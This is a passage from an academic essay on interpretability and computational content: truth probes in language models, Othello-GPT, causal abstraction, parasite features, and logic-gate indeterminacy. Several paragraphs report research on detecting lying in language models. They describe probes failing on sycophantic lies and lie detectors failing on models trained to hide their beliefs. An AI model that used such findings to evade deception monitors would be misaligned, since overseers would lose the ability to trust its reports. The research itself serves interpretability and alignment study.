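In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) presented evidence that language models represent the truth of factual statements linearly. One of their methods, *mass-mean probing*, subtracts the average activation for false sentences from the average for true ones and uses the difference as the truth direction. They found that a probe trained on both affirmative and negated sentences about one topic could succeed on other topics. But the direction for affirmative sentences about cities seemed to differ from that for negated ones, and one hypothesis they considered was that models have no single feature for truth.

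Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the difference with two directions. They approximate the activation vector for a sentence about topic *i* as

*a* = *μ*<sub>*i*</sub> + *τt*<sub>*G*</sub> + *τpt*<sub>*P*</sub>.

Here *μ*<sub>*i*</sub> is the average for the topic, *τ* is 1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and *p* is 1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. The *general truth direction* *t*<sub>*G*</sub> points from false to true in both kinds of sentence. The *polarity-sensitive direction* *t*<sub>*P*</sub> points from false to true in affirmative sentences and from true to false in negated ones.

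The formula explains why a probe can fail on negations. For affirmative sentences, true and false differ by 2(*t*<sub>*G*</sub> + *t*<sub>*P*</sub>), so a mass-mean probe trained on them points along *t*<sub>*G*</sub> + *t*<sub>*P*</sub>. For negated sentences, they differ by 2(*t*<sub>*G*</sub> − *t*<sub>*P*</sub>). The separation that the probe finds between true and false negated sentences is therefore proportional to

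(*t*<sub>*G*</sub> + *t*<sub>*P*</sub>) · (*t*<sub>*G*</sub> − *t*<sub>*P*</sub>) = |*t*<sub>*G*</sub>|<sup>2</sup> − |*t*<sub>*P*</sub>|<sup>2</sup>.

If the two directions have equal lengths, the separation is zero and the probe does no better than chance. If *t*<sub>*P*</sub> is longer, the probe systematically misclassifies negated sentences.

In LLaMA3-8B, *t*<sub>*G*</sub> separated true from false sentences of both kinds with an AUROC of 0.98. A classifier based on *t*<sub>*G*</sub> was right about 94 per cent of the time on topics it had not been trained on. It did equally well on 104 replies in role-play scenarios, such as one in which an estate agent with a sales target hides a termite problem. The training procedure found a similar arrangement of two directions in models from several other families. Each network has its own activation space, so this does not mean that one model's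 probe works on another.

The second term in the formula is not an ad hoc exception, because anyone can tell whether a sentence contains "not" without knowing whether the sentence is true, and a single direction covers every topic. But after Bürger and colleagues removed both directions, enough truth-related information remained to separate true from false sentences about cities, though the direction they used failed on other topics.

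The balance between the two directions also depends on the layer. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on affirmative sentences about cities at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B. In layers 4 to 10, the probes were nearly perfect on affirmative sentences but had an AUROC near 0 on negated ones. At layer 7, *t*<sub>*P*</sub> explained about 38 per cent of the variation related to truth, and *t*<sub>*G*</sub> about 10 per cent. At layer 12, the layer that Bürger and colleagues had studied, each explained about 33 per cent. In the middle layers, *t*<sub>*G*</sub> became dominant, and the probes worked on negated sentences too. We would expect this sequence from the formula, since a probe should reverse true and false on negated sentences when *t*<sub>*P*</sub> is longer and classify them correctly when *t*<sub>*G*</sub> is longer.

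A researcher who looked only at layer 7 would find a truth direction whose sign flipped, unlike one who looked at a middle layer. Herrmann and Levinstein can accept some dependence on layers, because the scheme could still be highly uniform if there were a general rule for which layer to read, such as a later one for more complex sentences.

### Transfer since 2025

Later tests have found that truth probes transfer well between some domains but not others. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained probes on three models of roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters. The probes' directions for different tasks were nearly at right angles, although probes did transfer among three sets of factual questions. They conclude that models have no universal direction for truth.

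But poor performance in a new domain does not always mean that the domain has its own scheme. Bao, Zhang and colleagues tested probes on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025). Probes trained on simple factual statements generally did better than probes trained on MMLU itself.

Angles between probes can also mislead. Suppose activations vary only along the first of two dimensions, and two probes have the directions (1, 5) and (1, −5). Their cosine similarity is −24/26, or about −0.92, so they point in almost opposite directions. Yet they classify every sentence the same way, because the second dimension never varies. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) corrected for this by weighting each dimension by how much the activations vary along it. The weighted measure accounted for 98 per cent of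 the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56 per cent for the ordinary cosine. This weakens the argument from right angles, but the transfer failures Azizian and colleagues observed still need an explanation.

Ying and colleagues propose that directions of different generality coexist in one model. They used Llama-3.3-70B and five kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. A probe trained on any one of them worked well on the others. But the probes scored only about 0.55 on two kinds of lying:

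- In *sycophantic* lying, the model drops its original answer to agree with a user who claims to be an expert.
- In *expectation-inverted* lying, a prompt tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so that a true statement counts as the lie.

The second result, a score near 0.5, suggests that the probes tracked neither literal truth nor what the user expected. If they had kept tracking literal truth, they would have scored close to 0, because the labels were reversed.

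When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the domains together, it did well on every one of them. So there was a general direction that training on single domains had missed. This is weaker evidence of uniformity than successful transfer, because the researchers used examples from every domain to choose the direction. They suggest that the direction may be a blend of narrower ones, and warn that even a broadly trained probe may miss new kinds of deception.

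The general direction also did badly on the criterion of use. In a smaller model, Llama-8B, the researchers pushed activations along different truth directions and measured how strongly the model favoured a correct answer over a wrong one, on a logarithmic scale. Directions specific to one domain raised this preference by 0.05 on average, while the general direction lowered it by 0.07. Both effects are small, but they suggest that the most useful direction for monitoring a model may not be one the model relies on.

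Difficulty limits transfer too. Poulis and colleagues used sentences such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of cities. A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five, while a probe trained on lists of five reached 0.82. The activations therefore carried information about the truth of the longer sentences, but along a different direction. Adding "Is the following correct?" before simple factual sentences also changed the truth directions, which were then almost at right angles to the old ones. However, the same instruction helped probes trained on arithmetic transfer to simple facts, so it did not reduce uniformity in every respect. The largest model tested had 9 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently.

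Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested four lie detectors, two of them activation probes, on 31 models with between 2 billion and a trillion parameters. When prompts led the models to lie, all four detectors worked better on more capable models. Cooney also tested the detectors on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs that contradicted what they said. The two probes and a detector based on the probabilities of the models' words did much worse on these models. The fourth detector, which read the models' written reasoning, still had a balanced accuracy of 0.82. Cooney notes that this score is partly an artefact, because he had used the written reasoning to verify the hidden beliefs. He concludes that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.

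### Black and white, mine and theirs

Some failures of uniformity come from the contents that researchers choose to look for. The best example involves Othello, a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves such as "F5 D6 C3", without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. The model learned to make legal moves with few mistakes. Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or blank. Goldstein and Levinstein report the best result, an error rate of 1.7 per cent.

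That result came from a probe with a hidden layer. Li and colleagues' linear probes were wrong about more than 20 per cent of the squares at every layer. The model seemed to represent the board, but not in a form that one direction per colour could capture.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("theirs"), instead of by colour. Their linear probes had an error rate below 1 per cent in the later layers with these labels, compared with about 25 per cent with black and white.

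| | Black to move | White to move |
|---|---|---|
| Black disc | mine | theirs |
| White disc | theirs | mine |

Suppose a positive value along some direction means "mine". On black's turns a positive value goes with a black disc, and on white's turns with a white one. The relation between sign and colour therefore reverses with every move. A linear probe for colour has to use the same direction on all moves, so the two cases cancel out and it can distinguish little more than occupied squares from empty ones. A probe with a hidden layer can recover the colour by combining the value with whose turn it is.

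Labeling the contents "mine" and "theirs" explains the model's play better than labeling them "black" and "white" and treating the turn as a context variable. In Othello, a legal move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. This is one rule for every move if the discs are mine and theirs, but it has to be written separately for each color if they are black and white. One could still use black and white, since an investigator can usually find out whose turn it is by counting moves, and the same turn variable applies to every square on the board.

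New labels can also hide exceptions. "Bent count" did this for the counter with crossed wires, but its definition needed a clause for each fault. The definition of "mine" is short and covers all 64 squares, and researchers can apply it to games they have never seen.

We can similarly redescribe the polarity-sensitive direction in the work of Bürger and colleagues. If we read *t*<sub>*P*</sub> as a direction for truth, its sign flips whenever a sentence contains "not". But the product *τp* is 1 both for "Paris is in France", which is true and affirmative, and for "Paris is not in France", which is false and negated. In both cases, the sentence without "not" is true. We can therefore read *t*<sub>*P*</sub> as standing for "this sentence would be true without its 'not'", and then its sign doesn't change. On that reading, the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B would represent whether the city is in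 the country, and later layers would incorporate the effect of "not". The same direction might instead reflect only that "Paris" and "France" often occur in the same texts. Sentences that pair a city with a foreign country it often appears alongside would help distinguish these two readings.

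## Can interventions expose a gerrymandered mapping?

A probe can succeed on activations that the rest of a network ignores, so researchers also test a mapping by changing the activations and observing the effect on the network's behaviour. Harding's experiments do this for one property at a time. *Causal abstraction* extends the method to a whole algorithm. It requires interventions on a detailed system to have the same effects as the corresponding interventions on a simpler model, under a mapping between the two. A gerrymandered mapping should fail this test, because whoever fitted it to the system's past behaviour had not seen how the system responds to interventions.

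### A circuit and a network

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Atticus Geiger, Jacqueline Harding and Thomas Icard describe a circuit with four inputs, each 0 or 1. A variable *B*<sub>1</sub> is 1 if the first two inputs are equal and 0 if they differ, and *B*<sub>2</sub> does the same for the last two. The output *C* is 1 if *B*<sub>1</sub> and *B*<sub>2</sub> have the same value, which happens when both pairs match or neither does.

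They also describe a small neural network that performs this task. In its first layer, unit 1 subtracts the second input from the first, unit 2 subtracts the first from the second, and both replace a negative result with 0. If the two inputs are equal, both units are 0. Otherwise one of them is 1. Units 3 and 4 do the same for the last two inputs. Later layers combine the four values into an output that is 0 when the circuit's *C* would be 1 and positive when *C* would be 0.

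We can map *B*<sub>1</sub> to units 1 and 2, reading them as 1 if they are equal and 0 if not, and map *B*<sub>2</sub> to units 3 and 4. We test this mapping with an *interchange intervention*. We run the network on one input, the base, but give units 1 and 2 the values they have on another input, the source. We then do the same to *B*<sub>1</sub> in the circuit and compare the results.

| | Base | Source | Base with *B*<sub>1</sub> from source |
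|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |
| Units 1 and 2 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Units 3 and 4 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Network's output | zero | zero | positive |
| *B*<sub>1</sub> and *B*<sub>2</sub> | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Circuit's output *C* | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The base and the source both give *C* = 1, but mixing them gives 0, and the network's output changes accordingly.

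Let *L* be the detailed system and *H* the simpler model. Write *L*<sub>*i*</sub> for the system under an intervention *i*, and Run(*L*<sub>*i*</sub>) for the values its variables then take. The mapping has two parts: *τ* translates states of *L* into states of *H*, and *ω* translates interventions. *H* is an abstraction of *L* under this mapping if, for every intervention *i* that *ω* covers,

*τ*(Run(*L*<sub>*i*</sub>)) = Run(*H*<sub>*ω*(*i*)</sub>).

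If the circuit is an abstraction of the network, intervening on the network and then translating the outcome gives the same result as translating the intervention and then performing it on the circuit. The abstraction is *constructive* if each of the circuit's variables corresponds to a separate group of units, with no overlap. This is a more exact version of Chalmers's demand that an implementation support counterfactuals.

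Suppose we add a fifth unit to the network that is 1 whenever the first two inputs are equal, but give it no outgoing connections. A probe could read *B*<sub>1</sub> from it perfectly. But copying its value from another run would never change the output, so a mapping that assigned *B*<sub>1</sub> to this unit would fail.

### Alignment maps

Each unit in this network belongs to one of the two variables, but in larger networks information about one variable is often spread over many neurons. Suppose *p* is 1 if the first pair matches and 0 if not, *q* is the same for the second pair, and a layer has two neurons with the values *p* + *q* and *p* − *q*. The neurons hold (2, 0) if both pairs match and (0, 0) if neither does. Copying the first neuron's value from the case with no matches into the case with two gives (0, 0), which changes *p* and *q* together. Copying the second neuron's value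 changes nothing.

We can change *p* alone if we first re-describe the layer in terms of *p*, half the sum of the neurons, and *q*, half their difference. We then set *p* to 0, leave *q* at 1, and convert back to neurons, which gives (1, −1). This kind of re-description is an *alignment map*, written *φ*. It must be reversible, so that every altered description corresponds to exactly one activation vector. An interchange intervention applies *φ* to the base and source activations, copies the chosen coordinates from source to base, and applies the inverse of *φ* to the result.

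For a real network, researchers have to search for *φ*. In *distributed alignment search*, they choose an algorithm, a layer, and the number of re-described coordinates that will stand for each variable. They then leave the network unchanged and train *φ* so that the network's outputs under interchange interventions match the algorithm's as often as possible. They score the result by its *interchange-intervention accuracy*, the proportion of new test interventions on which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

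Researchers usually require *φ* to be linear, like the sums and differences above. The definition of causal abstraction does not require this.

### A map for any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that the test becomes trivial if *φ* may be any reversible function. They make five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are *countable*, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of texts and of digital images.
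2. No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
3. In every layer, for each possible output, there is some activation vector that would make the network produce that output, without a tie.
4. The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables a neuron in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
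5. The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, every algorithm that solves the same task has an alignment map that scores perfectly on interchange interventions. The assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues show that transformers with random weights almost surely satisfy the second, if we ignore rounding. The third fails for some models, which cannot produce certain words whatever their activations, but this seems rare in practice.

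The proof constructs the map by handling each activation vector that occurs in a layer separately. This is possible because there are only countably many inputs, so only countably many of the uncountably many vectors in the layer's space ever occur. The map gives each of these vectors new coordinates, any one of which is enough to identify the whole vector. By the second assumption, each vector comes from a single input, so any one coordinate also determines the value of every variable in the algorithm. Any coordinate can therefore stand for *B*<sub>1</sub>.

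An interchange intervention then produces a mixture, such as serial number 52 in the coordinate for *B*<sub>1</sub> and 17 in all the others. No input gives this combination, so she can choose which activation vector it corresponds to. She works out what the algorithm would output if it took *B*<sub>1</sub> from input 52 and everything else from input 17. If the output would be "no", she chooses an activation vector that no input produces and that makes the later layers output "no". The third assumption ensures that there are enough such vectors for every mixture.

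The network gives the right answer under every intervention because she ran the algorithm first and put the answers into the map. The network only has to supply activation vectors for each output. Putnam labelled the rock in the same way, but his labels had to cover only one run, while this map covers every possible interchange.

### Networks that cannot do the task

A map can exist without anyone being able to find it, so Sutter and colleagues also trained maps. They compared no re-description, linear maps, and non-linear maps built as reversible neural networks of adjustable size.

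They began with a version of the two-equalities task in which each input is a list of four numbers instead of a single digit. They trained a network with three layers of 16 units until it was right more than 99 per cent of the time. With linear maps, the score for the algorithm with two equalities dropped substantially in the third layer, so a researcher might conclude that the two equalities are no longer separate by that point. With non-linear maps, the score was nearly perfect in every layer.

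They then used an untrained network with random weights, and their most complex maps still scored over 80 per cent. As training went on, simpler maps reached high scores too.

All the maps scored only about 50 per cent for the algorithm that copies the first of the four lists and then computes the answer in a single step. Further experiments suggested that the layers contained the information but the maps were too small to use it. A low score can therefore simply mean that the search was too weak.

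The second task was *indirect object identification*. A sentence introduces two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and stops just before naming the person Kristi gave something to. The model has to continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. The algorithm answers B if the order is ABAB and A if it is ABBA. Sutter and colleagues tested it on Pythia language models with between 31 million and 410 million parameters. Only the 160-million and 410-million models had learned the task, but non-linear maps could align the algorithm with all of the models. The scores were lower for the smallest trained models, but they were 100 per cent at every size for models with random weights.

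The theorem does not cover these random models, because it assumes that the network solves the task. An alignment map can't make a network solve a task it fails, since without an intervention the inverse of *φ* undoes *φ*. But interchange-intervention accuracy is measured during interventions, when a sufficiently flexible map can produce activations that lead to the right name. One precaution is to compare this score with the network's ordinary accuracy. If the network does much better with interventions than without, the map is probably supplying some of the answers.

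The largest model began to master the task at about step 3,000. A non-linear map with eight layers scored almost perfectly throughout training, even before the model had learned anything. Maps with one or two layers reached a perfect score only later in training, and linear maps nearly did so only when training was complete. The complexity a map needs to score well may therefore be more informative than the best score achieved.

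### Limits on the map

An obvious reply is to allow only linear maps. The codebook in the proof treats every activation vector separately, which a linear map cannot do. On the largest Pythia model, the scores of linear maps also rose roughly in line with the model's own ability. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them to think the model stores the variable linearly, but that they can't turn the intuition into an argument. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's ordinary accuracy, which suggests that they too can learn part of the task.

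Allowing only linear maps also risks missing real representations. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that language models represent numbers along a helix, and a researcher limited to linear maps may overlook such cases. But if she allows any map, she can find whatever algorithm she is looking for. Sutter and colleagues call this the *non-linear representation dilemma*. Without assuming linearity, researchers have no principled way to decide how much complexity in a map to accept for a given gain in accuracy. The debate about probe complexity had the same problem and never resolved it. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps where there is reason to expect linear representations, and otherwise some explicit trade-off between complexity and accuracy.

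Another reply is to require that the map work on inputs unlike those used to train it. The codebook is an extreme case of overfitting, because building it requires complete information about the inputs, the network and the algorithm. The theorem does not imply that anyone could learn such a map from some interventions and then use it for others. Sutter and colleagues trained maps for indirect object identification on one set of names and tested them on another, and the scores on the new names were low. In the main experiments, where the training and test data could share names, the maps had worked well on new test data. The result therefore depends on how the new inputs differ from the old ones, as it did for the truth probes that failed on negated sentences.

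In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard also argue that questions about content are best studied in connection with generalisation and prediction. They start from the common view that an internal state has its content partly because of its causes and effects within a working system. To describe those causes and effects, we have to divide the system into variables, and the algorithm we attribute to it helps us do so. If almost any algorithm fits, we can divide the system in almost any way, and we get too many claims about content.

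This fits their view that explaining an outcome means identifying what made a difference to it and answering questions about what would have happened if things had been different. A mapping that fails on new names doesn't help us answer such questions about those names, even if it scored 100 per cent on the old ones. One could object that every explanation has a limited range, and that a mapping for 50 names might be correct for those 50. But a researcher who wants to claim that a model tracks the order of the names, whatever they are, needs the mapping to extend to names she has not tried.

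### The inert gender neuron

A spurious map can also be linear and work on new inputs. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) introduces the problem with a thought experiment about English grammar. A competent language model continues "the key next to the counter" with "is" and "the keys next to the counter" with "are". It uses "is" after both "the man next to the counter" and "the woman next to the counter", so no mapping should make the subject's gender control the verb's number.

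They take a model in which a direction in some layer controls whether the verb is singular or plural. They then copy the model and add a neuron to that layer, which is −1 for masculine subjects and +1 for feminine ones. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so the copy behaves exactly like the original. Like the fifth unit in the small network, this neuron would fail an interchange intervention if tested alone.

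The alignment map, however, can use a diagonal direction, at 45 degrees to both the inert neuron and the direction for number. We can write each activation as a pair, with the inert neuron first and the position along the number direction second. Suppose a negative second value leads to "is" and a positive one to "are". Both subjects are singular, so the man might be (−1, −0.5) and the woman (1, −0.5), which differ only in the first value, by 2. If we copy only the coordinate along the diagonal from the woman to the man, the man's activation moves along the diagonal, which adds 1 to both values. The result is (0, 0.5), and the model now continues the sentence about the man with "are".

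The intervention has taken a difference from a place where the model ignores it and added it where it affects the output. An experimenter who saw only the sentences and the verbs would wrongly conclude that gender controls the number of the verb. Sutter, Yao and colleagues call the result of such an intervention a *parasite feature*. It combines a *discriminative direction*, which separates the inputs by some property, with a *steering direction*, which changes the output, although the two are causally unrelated in the model's ordinary processing.

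Real models have no neurons that someone has added in this way, but they do have directions that separate inputs by properties irrelevant to the task at hand. The general argument depends on how interventions work under a linear map. If *h*<sub>*b*</sub> and *h*<sub>*s*</sub> are the base and source activations, copying one coordinate gives

*h*<sub>new</sub> = *h*<sub>*b*</sub> + [*r* · (*h*<sub>*s*</sub> − *h*<sub>*b*</sub>)] *w*,

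where *r* is the direction the map reads from and *w* the direction it writes to. With a rotation, *r* and *w* must be the same, as they were in the example. With other linear maps they can differ, so the map can read from the discriminative direction and write mainly to the steering direction.

Let *k* be the distance that the intervention moves the activation along the steering direction for each unit of difference along the discriminative one. If the two inputs have the same gender, the move must be too small to change the verb, and if they have different genders, it must be large enough to change it. Both are possible if some *k* satisfies

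(*m* + *t*) / 2*d* < *k* < *g* / *s*.

On the left, each gender lies at least *d* from the midpoint between them, *t* is how far from zero an activation must be along the steering direction to determine the output, and *m* is the furthest that ordinary activations lie along that direction. On the right, *g* is the smallest gap between an ordinary activation and the threshold *t*, and *s* is the largest difference between two inputs of the same gender. If *d* = 5, *t* = 1, *m* = 2, *g* = 1 and *s* = 1, any *k* between 0.3 and 1 works. The two directions need not be related. Rotations can also produce parasites, but under stricter conditions, because they can't amplify a difference.

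### Agreement and addition

Sutter, Yao and colleagues then looked for parasites in real models. They used maps only slightly more flexible than rotations, which rotated the whole activation vector and then applied a linear map to two of its coordinates. For the task in which gender controls the verb, they trained maps on 400 pairs of sentences and tested them on 50 others. In Pythia-1B, the maps gave strong control over the verb. In Qwen2-1.5B, the best map raised the odds of the intended verb form about 17-fold, compared with about eightfold for the best rotation. In GPT-2 Medium, rotations did as well as the more flexible maps, at around 12-fold. Rotations may have found parasites there too, but the experiments do not settle this.

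The addition task is more worrying because its algorithm is plausible, whereas nobody would seriously propose that gender controls the number of a verb. To add 27 and 64, a person adds 7 and 4, writes 1 and carries 1 to the tens. Results on a benchmark for interpretability methods had suggested that Llama-3.1-8B might have an internal variable for the carried 1, but it could not be found with rotations. The sum 18 + 11 has no carry. If we copy the carry variable's value from that sum into 27 + 64, the answer should fall from 91 to 81.

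The more flexible maps changed the answer by ten with high accuracy on sums not used in training. The researchers then trained maps to use the same difference between sums to change the answer by each number from 1 to 9, and every map succeeded at least 96.6 per cent of the time. A carried 1 is worth ten, and no method of addition would make it worth seven. High accuracy on new sums would normally be good evidence for the variable, but because the maps could produce any of these effects, their success with ten is weak evidence that the model carries a 1 in this way.

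Requiring the map to work on new inputs does not solve the problem. In another experiment, the model judged whether sentences such as "The breakfast was impressive and rewarding" were positive or negative. The researchers trained a map to make the judgment depend on whether the noun had to do with food or entertainment. On nouns and adjectives that had not appeared in training, the map still made the intended answer about 37 times more probable relative to the other. It follows one simple rule without exceptions, so it would also do well on tests for uniformity and simplicity. It is arbitrary because the model itself doesn't judge sentiment by the noun's topic.

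### Checks for parasites

Other researchers can also train maps for absurd variants of a hypothesis, as with the carried 1 worth seven. They can then remove the directions the original map uses and see whether the model can still do its ordinary task. When Sutter and colleagues removed the two dimensions that controlled the carry, Llama's accuracy on addition fell from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. Removing two random dimensions left it at 99.12 per cent on average. The model therefore hardly needed the supposed carry variable to add. This evidence is strong but not conclusive, because models can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

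A third check compares where ordinary activations lie with where the intervention changes the output. The researchers moved activations to many points in the two dimensions and recorded how the output changed. For comparison, they did the same for genuine subject-verb number agreement, where singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions that produce matching verbs. In the parasitic cases, the two classes of input were separated along one diagonal, while the output changed along the other. Ordinary sums with and without a carry both lay in a region where the intervention changed nothing, and only the map linked the difference between them to a change of ten.

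An earlier dispute suggests why a single check may not be enough. Makelov and colleagues described "interpretability illusions", in which an intervention combines a direction that later layers ignore with one that is normally inactive. Wu and colleagues replied that a genuine representation might lie partly along an ignored direction, so using one is not necessarily a mistake. This reply applies less to parasite features, because neither direction has to be ignored or inactive. For example, the model may use gender to choose between "he" and "she" but not between "is" and "are".

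But to call a feature parasitic, we have to know that its two directions are causally unrelated, and Sutter, Yao and colleagues do not fully define "causally unrelated". They offer two conditions, either of which they think is generally sufficient: the properties are unrelated in the training data, as gender and verb number are, or moving along the discriminative direction does not affect the point at which the steering direction changes the output. For addition, they have to rely more on the other checks, because we would expect the carry and the tens digit to be linked. They also note that finding a parasitic feature does not show that the real variable is absent. Llama may represent the carry non-linearly, in which case these maps would not find it.

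### Changes of coordinates

An alignment map is a re-description, so we can also ask which re-descriptions are harmless. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* describes a second circuit for the two-equalities task that stores different values from the first. *D*<sub>1</sub> records whether the first pair matches, *D*<sub>2</sub> holds the final answer, and the output copies *D*<sub>2</sub>. We can re-describe this circuit as the original one by letting *B*<sub>1</sub> be *D*<sub>1</sub> and letting *B*<sub>2</sub> be 1 when *D*<sub>1</sub> and *D*<sub>2</sub> are equal and 0 otherwise. The re-description is reversible, and every prediction remains correct if we translate the interventions too.

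However, the translated interventions are odd. To change *B*<sub>1</sub> while keeping *B*<sub>2</sub> fixed, an experimenter has to change both *D*<sub>1</sub> and *D*<sub>2</sub>, and the value she writes into *D*<sub>2</sub> depends on what is already stored. She also cannot find *B*<sub>2</sub> in one part of the circuit, because its value depends on both parts.

In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) work out which changes of this kind are safe. They consider a network whose coordinates are divided into blocks, one for each concept. Two networks trained separately may represent the same concept in corresponding blocks but use different coordinates within them. The authors prove that a change of coordinates preserves every constructive abstraction built on the blocks if and only if it consists of two steps. It may rearrange the values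 within each block in any reversible way, and then move coordinates to new positions, provided that we keep track of which concept each one belongs to. The re-description of the second circuit does not qualify, because it mixes information from different blocks.

A change that breaks this rule must spoil at least one abstraction, but it can leave a particular one intact. For example, say there are two blocks of two binary digits, and each concept is whether the digits in its block differ. Flipping both digits in the first block whenever the first digit of the second block is 1 mixes the blocks. But flipping both digits doesn't change whether they differ, so this abstraction survives.

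In a small experiment with artificial data, Zaghw and colleagues transferred interventions between separately trained networks by fitting a map for each block, and the intended effects stayed approximately the same. This is a reason to treat whole blocks, rather than the individual coordinates inside them, as vehicles. It does not help researchers choose the blocks, because the theorem assumes that an abstraction already holds. The changes it permits would preserve an abstraction built on a parasite feature as faithfully as any other.

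## Is there always one correct mapping?

Two mappings can disagree and still pass every test equally well. In *The indeterminacy of computation*, Fresco, Copeland and Wolf (2021) give the example of an electronic gate with two inputs and one output. Each wire carries either a low voltage (0.2 to 0.7 volts) or a high one (1.0 to 1.5 volts). The output is high only when both inputs are high. If we read high as 1 (true) and low as 0 (false), the gate computes AND, which is true only if both inputs are true. If we read high as 0 and low as 1, it computes OR, which is true if at least one input is true.

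| Input voltages | Output voltage | High is 1: AND | High is 0: OR |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| low, high | low | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| high, low | low | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

Both readings apply one rule to all three wires without exceptions, and they are equally short because they differ only in which voltage counts as 1. They also predict the same result for every intervention. Suppose both inputs are high and an experimenter forces the first one low. On the AND reading, the inputs change from 1, 1 to 0, 1, so the output should change from 1 to 0, which is high to low. On the OR reading, the inputs change from 0, 0 to 1, 0, so the output should change from 0 to 1, which is also high to low.

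The tests do rule out most other readings. There are 16 functions from two binary inputs to one binary output. If we could label each wire separately, eight of them would fit the gate, but if the same voltage must mean the same digit on every wire, only AND and OR remain. Fresco and colleagues therefore reject the view that every physical system computes everything. A list of which output voltages follow which input voltages is a scientific hypothesis about the gate, so we can't choose it at will.

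Some gates compute the same function whichever voltage counts as 1. A NOT gate, for example, turns high into low and low into high, so it computes NOT either way. Such functions become rarer as the number of inputs grows, falling from a quarter of the functions with two inputs to one in 65,536 of those with five. Even with a NOT gate, we know which function it computes but not whether a high voltage means "true" or "false".

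The same problem arises when voltages vary smoothly. Suppose a box adds its two input voltages, so that 2 volts and 3 volts give 5. If each voltage stands for its own number, the box has added 2 and 3. If the voltages stand for base-10 logarithms, it has multiplied 100 by 1,000 to get 100,000. Fresco and colleagues argue that the box does not plainly add, because accumulating voltage is a physical process, not the addition of numbers. They see the same ambiguity in a neuron that helps locusts escape from objects on a collision course, whose cell body can be read as adding numbers or as multiplying them by adding their logarithms.

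### What could break the tie

Shagrir argues that content sometimes determines which function a system computes. In his example, a device moves a robot arm in response to two pressure sensors. In one setting, the device receives voltages between 5 and 10 volts and pressure on either sensor moves the arm, so we would call it an OR gate. In another, it receives voltages below 5 volts and the arm moves only if both sensors are pressed, so we would call it an AND gate. Because the device has the same causal organisation in both settings, Shagrir concludes that the difference lies in what the voltages represent. This challenges Egan's view that a system's computations are real but content is only a gloss, since if content helps determine the computation, then the computation is partly a gloss too.

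Egan, in *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*, answers that the deciding facts are causal. The arm moves differently because the device responds differently to different voltages, and once we specify those responses, content has no indeterminacy left to resolve. The simple gate is a problem for this reply, because the table above specifies all the gate's responses and still allows both readings. But Shagrir's answer has the same drawback as other semantic accounts of computation, since it needs a theory of content that doesn't start from the computation.

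In *Computation without Representation*, Piccinini (2008) holds that functional properties determine a system's computational states, and that we can specify those properties without mentioning content. We can apply this by asking what the gate does for a larger machine, such as a safe with two keys. Turning a key makes one of the inputs high, and a high output opens the lock. The safe opens only if someone turns both keys, which sounds like AND, but this also means that it stays shut if someone leaves either key unturned, which sounds like OR. Appealing to the gate's purpose doesn't seem to settle the matter, because the gate is surely there to keep the safe shut as well as to open it.

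The larger machine determines what the voltages stand for, because a high input means a turned key on both readings. It leaves undetermined only whether a turned key counts as 1 or 0, which seems more like a convention than an undiscovered fact. So the ambiguity between AND and OR is a bigger problem for claims about which mathematical function internal states compute than for claims about what they represent in the world.

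Joe Dewhurst avoids the tie between mappings by identifying the computation with the physical voltages. Fresco and colleagues object that an electrical AND gate and a hydraulic one would then compute different functions, as would two electrical AND gates that work at different voltages. Worse, an AND gate and an OR gate could compute the same function.

Fresco and colleagues think nothing needs to break the tie. They speculate that a brain with limited resources might even benefit from it, by using one structure for several tasks that each rely on a different function. But a neuroscientist who claims that a neuron multiplies rather than adds still has to give a reason, and she has to look beyond the neuron's inputs and outputs to find one. She could check, for example, whether neighbouring structures supply the neuron with logarithms. Some ties may therefore exist only when we study a component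 by itself.

### Rabbits and cherries

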